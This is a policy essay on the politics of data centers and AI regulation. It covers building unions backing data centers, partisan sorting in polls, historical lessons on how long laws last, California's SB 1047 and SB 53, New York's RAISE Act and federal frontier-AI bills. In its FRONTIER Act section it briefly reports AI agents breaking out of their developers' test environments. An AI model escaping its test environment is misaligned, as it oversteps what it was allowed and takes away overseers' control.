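Most building unions were never in the coalition against data centers, so companies did not have to persuade them to leave it. On September 28, 2026, AI and investment firms and several unions announced the American Infrastructure Alliance, which calls itself the first nationwide coalition of labor and business of its kind (American Infrastructure Alliance, 2026). Its backers include OpenAI, SoftBank, the private equity firm Blackstone and its data center company, QTS. The unions represent electricians, plumbers and pipefitters, ironworkers, sheet metal workers and insulators.

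*AI giants, unions join forces for data center fight* (Nichols, 2026) reports that the alliance wants to work with state and local officials on data center standards in 2027 and hopes to head off moratoriums in return. The alliance planned to start in Texas, Georgia, Ohio, Iowa, Pennsylvania, Indiana and South Carolina. In its own Ohio polling, 67% viewed data centers unfavorably and 18% favorably, but the numbers flipped when data centers pledged to keep electricity costs low, create jobs and generate tax revenue. The alliance is therefore offering roughly what the public would accept, according to its poll.

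The unions support data centers because building them takes many electricians and pipefitters, and the work pays well without a college degree. Kenneth Cooper, president of the electricians' union, said that "blanket bans on necessary infrastructure projects would set back our economy" and threaten middle-class jobs. The OpenAI and Oracle campus in Saline Township, Michigan, which the township board had voted to reject, should employ more than 2,500 tradespeople and apprentices, according to NABTU's *North America's Building Trades Unions Announce Data Center Agreement* (2026). GBCA reports that OpenAI estimates its plans up to 2030 will take about 20% more skilled tradespeople than now exist, and that the company has put $1.5 million into training and recruiting them.

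Critics reply that construction jobs end when the building is finished. This matters to a town but less to an electrician, who expects to move from site to site and needs new ones to keep opening. A national moratorium would therefore hurt the union more than a township's, because it would stop all new data center projects instead of one.

Supporters also argue that data centers help the economy grow. Goldman Sachs expected American investment in AI to reach about $600 billion in 2026, or 2% of the economy, according to Axios. The think tank ITIF (2026) argues that blocking data centers may save some land now but will leave the country with less investment and less able to compete. Many supporters also cite the race with China, but in the Rainey Center's poll, arguments about taxes and jobs did better, and beating China came last when voters ranked seven priorities for data centers.

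Besides Maine's vetoed moratorium, the unions worked against ending Virginia's sales tax exemption for data centers and against proposed Illinois standards that would have made data centers supply their own energy, PublicSource reports. The Illinois requirement resembles what companies had promised voluntarily in the Ratepayer Protection Pledge. Offering unions something in a bill does not always win their support. In *Unions flex muscle as states weigh data center rules*, one backer of a state bill told E&E News that winning labor over would have been impossible without an incentive, and that the unions opposed the bill anyway.

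Other unions see AI mainly as a threat to their members' jobs. The Teamsters want to require a human safety operator in self-driving trucks and taxis. Arthur Wheaton, who directs labor studies at a Cornell center in Buffalo, told Bomey that "there is no single voice for labor." Jacobin's *The Fight Over Data Centers Is Dividing the Labor Movement* (2026) argues that the building unions could still make common cause with opponents, because public anger puts them in a good position to demand safety measures and job protection from AI companies. They would give up some of that bargaining power if they promised in advance to fight moratoriums.

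Unions disagree mostly about construction. An electricians' union has an obvious reason to oppose a moratorium on data center construction, but not to oppose safety tests for AI models or limits on using AI to monitor workers. If a campaign ties AI rules to a moratorium, it turns the building unions into opponents of both. This is one of the better arguments for keeping the two demands separate.

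### When the issue becomes one party's

A partner can also leave even if opponents offer no concession, because the cause has become associated with the other party. Political scientists call it sorting when people's opinions on an issue increasingly line up with their party.

Politico's January 2026 poll of 2,093 adults shows how quickly this could happen. In it, 61% of Trump voters and 49% of Kamala Harris voters favored a plan to build more data centers in the United States. When the pollsters asked about a push by Trump to develop AI models by building data centers, support fell to 28% among Harris voters, and from 36% to 15% among people undecided about the midterms, according to Plautz and Marshall. The second question added AI as well as Trump, so the poll cannot separate their effects. Barry Rabe, a political scientist at the University of Michigan, thought Trump's name caused most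 of the drop, because support fell most among Democrats and undecided voters.

The change since then fits with partisan sorting. In January, the poll found that 37% would support a data center within three miles of home and 28% would oppose one, with similar results in both parties. By July, Harris voters were 20 points more likely than Trump voters to be opposed. *The opposition to data centers* (2026), by Public First, which runs the poll, reports that support fell most among Democrats and that Democratic voters increasingly see opposing data centers as their party's position. In May, by contrast, voters in the Rainey Center's poll trusted the two parties equally on data centers, at 38% each.

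Some advocates are trying to speed up the loss of partners. Power 107's *Poll* quotes the head of the American Energy Institute, who says that opposition to data centers is not "organic or purely local" and points to foreign billionaires' money. A Republican farmer who believed this would have a reason to skip the next meeting.

Politicians' positions have been much less tidy than the polls, with candidates in both parties attacking those who had welcomed data centers. Governor Greg Abbott of Texas, a Republican, promoted data centers until opinion turned. He halted approvals for new ones in August and said weeks later that the companies had "dug their own grave", Nichols reports. In Pennsylvania, Governor Josh Shapiro, a Democrat, celebrated a $20 billion Amazon investment in 2025, then signed strict new requirements for developers while his Republican opponent campaigned on a halt. In Wisconsin,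 Tom Tiffany, a close Trump ally running for governor, ran advertisements attacking his Democratic opponent for suggesting that the state could be an AI data hub for the world.

In Murdock, Nebraska, a village of about 275 people, conservative farmers and the state's Sierra Club chapter filled the firehouse to oppose data center development, with labor leaders on the other side, according to WHYY's *In a divided America, the left and right unite*. The surrounding county later approved a 12-month moratorium. Together with the November votes in towns that Trump had won, this is fairly strong evidence that party matters less once a project is nearby. Opposition to fracking in New York also crossed party lines at first, but it split later, when the question became national.

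In January, linking data centers to Trump and AI made data centers less popular overall, so organizers who want quick gains have a reason to widen the campaign this way. They would gain Democrats and undecided voters but risk losing the Republicans who supply many of the local majorities. Republicans can still oppose a Republican White House on AI, however. In 2025 the 17 Republican governors defended their states' powers when they objected to a ban that Trump's AI adviser, David Sacks, supported.

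## Writing a law that outlasts the complaint behind it

A coalition that turns down every concession and passes a law can still lose that law. Denton, Texas, for example, kept its fracking ban for about seven months. A law is durable if it still does what its supporters intended years later. Opponents can repeal it, a higher government can preempt it, and officials can neglect to enforce it. The people who campaigned for it can also move on, leaving nobody to notice that it has stopped working.

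Laws that grow out of data center fights are especially at risk of losing supporters, because most complaints are about a particular site. Understanding AI cites an observation in Wired that factories making servers and electrical gear for data centers meet almost no opposition.

Durability also affects which bill is worth a campaign. In the earlier example, a plain halt on construction had a 10% chance of becoming law and an AI safety bill had a 4% chance. If the halt would last one year and the safety law ten, the expected time in force is 0.1 years for the halt and 0.4 years for the safety bill. Neighbors might reasonably prefer the halt anyway, since a year's delay can make a developer give up.

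### Why some reforms last

*Reforms at Risk* (2008), by the political scientist Eric Patashnik, follows several American reforms for years after Congress passed them. Both the reforms that lasted and those that fell apart had passed with large bipartisan majorities.

The 1978 law that deregulated airlines also scheduled the closure of the Civil Aeronautics Board, which had set fares and routes. When some people later wanted the old system back, no agency existed to run it, and airlines had spent heavily on new hubs. The Tax Reform Act of 1986 closed many loopholes in exchange for lower rates. But the same committees kept writing tax law and the same lobbyists kept visiting them, so Congress soon added new tax breaks.

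The shortest-lived example is a 1988 expansion of Medicare, the health insurance program for older Americans. Congress repealed most of it after about a year and a half because better-off retirees objected to the surtax that helped pay for it. AARP, the largest organization of older Americans, had endorsed the law, but many of its members then turned against it. The same could happen to a residents' group if its leaders endorsed an AI law that its members had barely discussed.

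Patashnik concluded that a reform tends to last if it changes who holds power and leads people to make plans and investments that depend on it. The comparison with an AI safety law is loose, because most of the reforms in his book took favors away from special interests, while an AI safety law would put new duties on a few rich companies. It still suggests asking who would be worse off if the law disappeared.

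### Fallout and the 1963 test ban

Nuclear testing in the 1950s gave people far from any test site something close to a local grievance. In 1954 ash from an American hydrogen bomb test in the Pacific fell on a Japanese fishing boat and sickened its crew, one of whom died within months. Fallout contained strontium-90, which the body treats like calcium, so it passed from grass to cows to milk and into children's bones. Scientists and volunteers in St. Louis collected baby teeth to measure it. Disarmament groups such as SANE, founded in 1957, used the danger to children to reach parents who had no particular view on arms policy.

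The United States, the Soviet Union and Britain signed the Partial Test Ban Treaty in August 1963. It banned nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and underwater but left underground tests legal, partly because the Americans wanted seven inspections a year to catch cheating and the Soviets offered three. To win over the military, the Kennedy administration promised a vigorous program of underground tests. The Senate approved the treaty 80–19.

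The United States then conducted about twice as many nuclear tests as it had before the treaty, and didn't stop until 1992. But most of the fallout was gone, and so was most of the public concern. In *From Activism to Apathy* (1984), the historian Paul Boyer reports that 64% of Americans named nuclear war as the country's most urgent problem in 1959, but only 16% did by the mid-1960s. Boyer gives several explanations, including the Vietnam War, which took up much of the activists' energy, so the drop can't be blamed on the treaty alone.

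The treaty has been very durable as a public health measure because its three original signers have kept to it. It did much less for disarmament, and it may have made further steps harder by removing the complaint that had brought in the parents. A developer that moves to a remote site could likewise remove the complaint behind a data center campaign.

The treaty was still worth having because children were better off with cleaner milk, but disarmament needed its own supporters. The antinuclear movement eventually found them. In June 1982, long after fallout had stopped being the main worry, roughly a million people rallied for disarmament in New York.

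### Prohibition

The Anti-Saloon League, founded in Ohio in 1893, had one demand and would support any politician who voted for it, regardless of party and even if the politician drank. It started with local votes to close saloons, moved on to statewide bans, and then asked for a constitutional amendment. Its allies included Protestant churches, progressive reformers, factory owners who wanted sober workers, and the Ku Klux Klan. These groups probably could not have agreed on a longer list of demands. The states ratified the Eighteenth Amendment in January 1919, and national Prohibition began a year later.

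A constitutional amendment is the hardest kind of American law to repeal, because repeal takes two-thirds of each house of Congress and three-quarters of the states. Prohibition still lasted less than 14 years, ending in December 1933.

Much of the trouble began because the Eighteenth Amendment banned "intoxicating liquors" without defining them. Congress's enforcement law set the limit at half a percent alcohol, which covered beer and wine, though some people who hated saloons had expected to keep them. The federal government started with only about 1,500 agents to enforce the ban nationwide, and New York repealed its own enforcement law in 1923.

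The League also weakened after it won. K. Austin Kerr's history *Organized for Prohibition* (1985) describes the League's leaders quarreling over whether to concentrate on enforcement or education while donations fell. People who had joined to close the saloons had less reason to keep giving once the saloons had closed. Opponents had more and more reasons to organize, including crime, personal liberty and, once the Depression came, the taxes and jobs that legal alcohol would bring.

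A single demand therefore helped the League win but did little to keep its supporters afterwards. The laws closest to its original local campaigns lasted much longer. Mississippi stayed dry until 1966, and some counties still ban alcohol sales. In those places most people living under the ban wanted it, and the same is true of most towns that voted to limit data centers in November 2026.

### From SB 1047 to SB 53

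California's SB 1047 had an unusually broad coalition for a bill about catastrophic AI risk. Its official sponsors were the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, Economic Security Project Action and the youth group Encode Justice. Its supporters also included SAG-AFTRA, Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio, Elon Musk, more than a hundred people in the entertainment industry and a similar number of current and former AI company employees. OpenAI, Google, Meta, many investors and several Democratic members of Congress, including Nancy Pelosi, opposed it.

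The bill would have made developers of the most expensive models take reasonable care to prevent catastrophic harm, keep the ability to shut a model down, and hire outside auditors. Senator Scott Wiener weakened it in August 2024, dropping a proposed new agency and limiting the attorney general's power to sue before any harm occurred. Anthropic, which had asked for changes, then said the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs, and the legislature passed it.

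Governor Newsom vetoed SB 1047 on September 29, 2024. He argued that it could give people a false sense of security by covering only the largest and most expensive models, when smaller ones might be just as dangerous. He also objected that its rules applied whether or not a company was using a model for something risky. His critics blamed the veto on industry lobbying. Newsom asked a group of experts to recommend a different approach, and their June 2025 report favored transparency, incident reporting and whistleblower protection.

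Wiener's next bill, SB 53, closely followed that advice, and Newsom signed it exactly a year after the veto. The law makes large AI developers publish a safety plan and follow it, and report serious incidents to the state. It drops the vetoed bill's duty of reasonable care, shutdown requirement and outside audits.

| | SB 1047, vetoed in 2024 | SB 53, signed in 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Main duty | Take reasonable care to prevent catastrophic harm | Publish a safety plan and follow it |
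| Shutdown ability | Required | Not required |
| Outside audits | Every year | None |
| Incident reports | Within 72 hours | Within 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in immediate danger |
| Largest fine | A share of the cost of training the model | $1 million per violation |
| Protection for whistleblowers | Yes | Yes |

Encode and Economic Security Project Action stayed on as sponsors, and the Secure AI Project joined them. The Hollywood campaign was very visible in 2024 but much less so in 2025. Anthropic moved from lukewarm approval to a full endorsement.

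The law's narrower text explains its passage better than the size of its coalition does. The wider coalition of unions, actors and famous scientists had already helped get a bill through the legislature in 2024, but that didn't persuade the governor. He changed his decision because the new bill was less burdensome for companies, most of which already published some kind of safety plan. The new bill also gained Anthropic's support, but only because it required less.

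Other things changed that year too. Newsom's own experts had supplied the recommendations, which made it awkward for him to refuse. Congress had also just failed to block state AI laws, as the last section described. We can't tell whether Newsom would have signed SB 1047 if it had reached his desk in September 2025.

Neither bill dealt with data centers' effects on their neighbors. SB 53 even bars California's cities and counties from making new rules on how developers manage catastrophic risk, though it leaves their zoning powers alone.

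### New York's RAISE Act

New York's legislature passed a stronger bill, the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act, in June 2025. It would have banned companies from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, with fines of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million after that. Governor Hochul signed it in December only after the legislature's leaders agreed to amendments that brought it close to SB 53. The amendments removed the ban on risky releases and cut the maximum fines to $1 million and $3 million.

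New York kept or added some provisions that California's law lacks. Companies must report an incident within 72 hours, compared with 15 days in California, and the amended law creates an office within the state's financial regulator to oversee the companies. The law takes effect in January 2027.

*Toward a Federal Framework*, from the think tank Center for Strategic and International Studies, identifies the common ground among frontier AI laws as safety plans that companies write and publish. A law requiring such plans may last, because a company has little reason to spend money trying to repeal a law it would mostly obey anyway. But because each company writes its own plan, the law may change very little about how companies build their models.

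### The federal bill that got smaller

The biggest threat to both state laws came from Washington. In June 2026 Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a 269-page draft called the Great American AI Act. It would have barred states for three years from regulating how companies develop AI models, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's analysis *Frontier AI Goes Federal*. The draft also went well beyond safety, with a study of content moderation and a requirement that companies disclose mass layoffs related to AI.

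*The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* (Washington Examiner, 2026) reports that industry, civil society and labor groups all opposed the wide draft. Bullock (2026), in *Congress Should Do Something*, called it the best federal framework for frontier AI safety so far but judged it "net-negative as written" because it would override so many state laws.

On July 23, seven weeks after the draft came out, Obernolte and Trahan introduced only its core, the FRONTIER Act, which covers oversight of the most advanced models. *Congress moves at tech pace*, a post on LessWrong, lists four more sponsors from both parties. One of them, Indiana Republican Erin Houchin, pointed to an AI system that had broken out of its developer's testing environment that week, according to a release from Trahan's office.

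Houchin's reason is an example of how AI laws can gain support from events unrelated to data centers. After a summer in which AI agents escaped their test environments, a group of organizations sent the Senate a letter, which ARI (2026) published on September 16. The group included Consumer Reports, Common Sense Media, the Institute for Family Studies and all three of SB 1047's original sponsors. They asked for binding safety standards set by the government, mandatory independent audits, and a federal minimum that leaves states free to go further. None of their requests concerned electricity, water or land.

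### Three proposals in December 2026

By early December, Congress had three serious proposals to regulate the most advanced AI models. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) compared them in *The strongest AI bills yet*, written for the AI policy newsletter Transformer. Each would set up a regulator in the Commerce Department, create a system for evaluating advanced models, and let the government block dangerous ones. None would preempt stronger state laws, which Hashim and colleagues call a remarkable shift.

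| | FRONTIER Act, revised | MONITOR Act | SAFE AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sponsors | Trahan, a Democrat | Senator Adam Schiff of California, a Democrat | Two Democrats, Sara Jacobs and Don Beyer, and a Republican, Celeste Maloy |
| Federal safety rules | No binding standards | Approval before a model's release | Binding standards set by the government |
| Who tests the models | Independent organizations | Independent organizations | Government staff inside the companies |
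| Most unusual feature | Least prescriptive of the three | A licensing system | Developers liable when a model's unintended actions harm others |

The SAFE AI Act is still a discussion draft. Beyer's office released the text on December 2, according to Targeted News Service. The bill would also let the government limit how fast companies increase their models' abilities, which could mean banning fully automated AI research. In *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, 2026), Maloy, the bill's only Republican sponsor, stressed that it "leaves room for Utah and other states" to write their own safeguards. Preemption was the main objection to the June draft, and leaving it out seems to help win over a Republican.

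Obernolte, who led the original FRONTIER Act, isn't sponsoring the revised version, though Trahan says they are still talking. The revision also falls short of the September letter's minimum because it has no binding standards. So a bill can lose the Republican who led it and still not satisfy the safety groups.

None of the provisions that Hashim and colleagues describe addresses a local complaint. The sponsors' statements come closest with Jacobs's promise that states could adopt stronger protections "for their communities". A federal minimum of this kind wouldn't stop a state from overriding its own towns, which is how Denton lost its ban. For someone in Howell Township, the three bills are about as relevant as any other national law on a dangerous industry.

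### What the November elections changed

Democrats won both chambers of Congress, and by the next morning the Associated Press had counted at least seven Republican Senate seats and more than two dozen House districts that had changed hands, according to *What the 'Blue Wave' in the 2026 U.S. midterm election means* (Franzen, 2026). That morning, Hashim (2026) wrote in *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy* that the party might end up with 56 senators and as many as 261 representatives.

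With 56 senators, Democrats would need four Republicans to reach the 60 votes that most bills require. But President Trump could still veto any bill, as Revell (2026) notes in *How Democrats’ midterm gains could reshape the political landscape for AI*. Overriding a veto takes two-thirds of each chamber, so on Hashim's figures Democrats would need 11 Republican senators and 29 Republican representatives. Hashim still expected a strong AI law within the first few months of 2027, partly because heavy midterm losses might make Trump more willing to sign one.

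Politicians already disagree about what the election result meant. Trahan (2026), in *Voters want rules for AI. Democrats are ready to write them*, argues that voters backed AI guardrails and that Democrats can't wait until 2028 to deliver them. Hashim also wants strong laws, but thinks AI decided few votes outside certain local races and ballot measures. Hashim's reading is more convincing because Trahan has a bill to promote. It also matters for how long a law lasts, since legislators who don't think AI won them their seats will worry less about losing votes if they let the law weaken.

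Hashim cites a Goldman Sachs warning that short-term moratoriums could affect about 45% of the planned expansion in US data center capacity. That is a lot of construction, but it matters that these moratoriums are short-term.

The industry hasn't given up on preemption either. In late November the trade group CCIA argued for a single national rulebook, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). Congress can turn a federal minimum that leaves state laws alone into a maximum by adding a short amendment to an unrelated bill, the same method that supporters of the 2025 ban on state AI laws tried.

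### Checks to run on a bill

Campaigners can look for weaknesses like these while they can still change the text.

A law may last longer if an agency is responsible for enforcing it, because the agency has staff who notice violations and a reason to defend its budget. California's SB 53 sends incident reports to the state's emergency office, which has many other duties, while New York will have an office devoted to AI developers. An agency isn't enough by itself. Prohibition had federal agents and was still repealed, and Congress can cut an agency's funding without repealing the law. Superfund kept its agency after 1995 but lost the taxes that had paid for many of its cleanups.

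**Can the people the law protects sue?** The Americans with Disabilities Act lets disabled people sue employers and businesses themselves, so enforcement doesn't depend entirely on who is president. But lawsuits also give courts a chance to narrow the law. In 1999 and 2002 the Supreme Court read its definition of disability so narrowly that many people lost its protection. The disability groups were still organized, and in 2008 Congress passed a fix they had negotiated with business groups. SB 53 lets whistleblowers sue over retaliation and leaves the rest of its enforcement to the attorney general. The SAFE AI Act's liability rules would go much further.

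The FRONTIER and MONITOR bills would create paid work for independent organizations that test models. In a release carried by Capitol Releases, Andrew Freedman of Fathom, a group that promotes this approach, praised the July version of FRONTIER for favoring "a competitive market of independent verifiers". Like the airlines after 1978, the testing organizations would have invested in the new system and would lobby to keep it. They might also lobby to keep the tests easy if the companies they test are their customers.

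The White House has already started to create a group with a financial interest in keeping AI safety audits. Hashim and colleagues report that its SI Force gave leading AI developers until December 31 to hire outside safety auditors. A later president could cancel that requirement, but by then the auditors would stand to lose contracts.

Most of the SAFE AI Act would take effect 18 months after passage, although the Commerce Secretary would get emergency powers almost immediately. If Congress passed it in April 2027, the main duties would begin in October 2028, weeks before a presidential election. Companies would have had 18 months to campaign for a delay, and the public would have seen few of the benefits.

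| Law or bill | Agency | Who can sue | Who has a continuing stake |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prohibition | A small federal unit | Mainly the government | Few people who could say so openly |
| Americans with Disabilities Act | Several federal agencies | Disabled people | Millions of people and their organizations |
| SB 53 | No new one | The attorney general, and whistleblowers over retaliation | Safety groups |
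| RAISE Act | A new state office | The attorney general | Safety groups and the office's staff |
| FRONTIER and MONITOR | A new federal regulator | Not a main feature | Independent testing organizations |
| SAFE AI Act | A new federal regulator | People harmed by a model's unintended actions | Those people and their lawyers |

A data center law would probably get more lasting support from people who live beside a finished data center than from those who blocked one. Residents beside a finished one will hear it every night and pay the local electricity rates for decades. If the law gave them published figures on noise, water and power, and let them sue when a company broke its promises, it would have supporters for as long as the building stood. Similarly, California's ban on new nuclear plants has lasted because the waste that justified it is still there. Writing a rule on AI testing that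 the same residents would defend would be much harder, because most of them would never know whether a company had run the tests.
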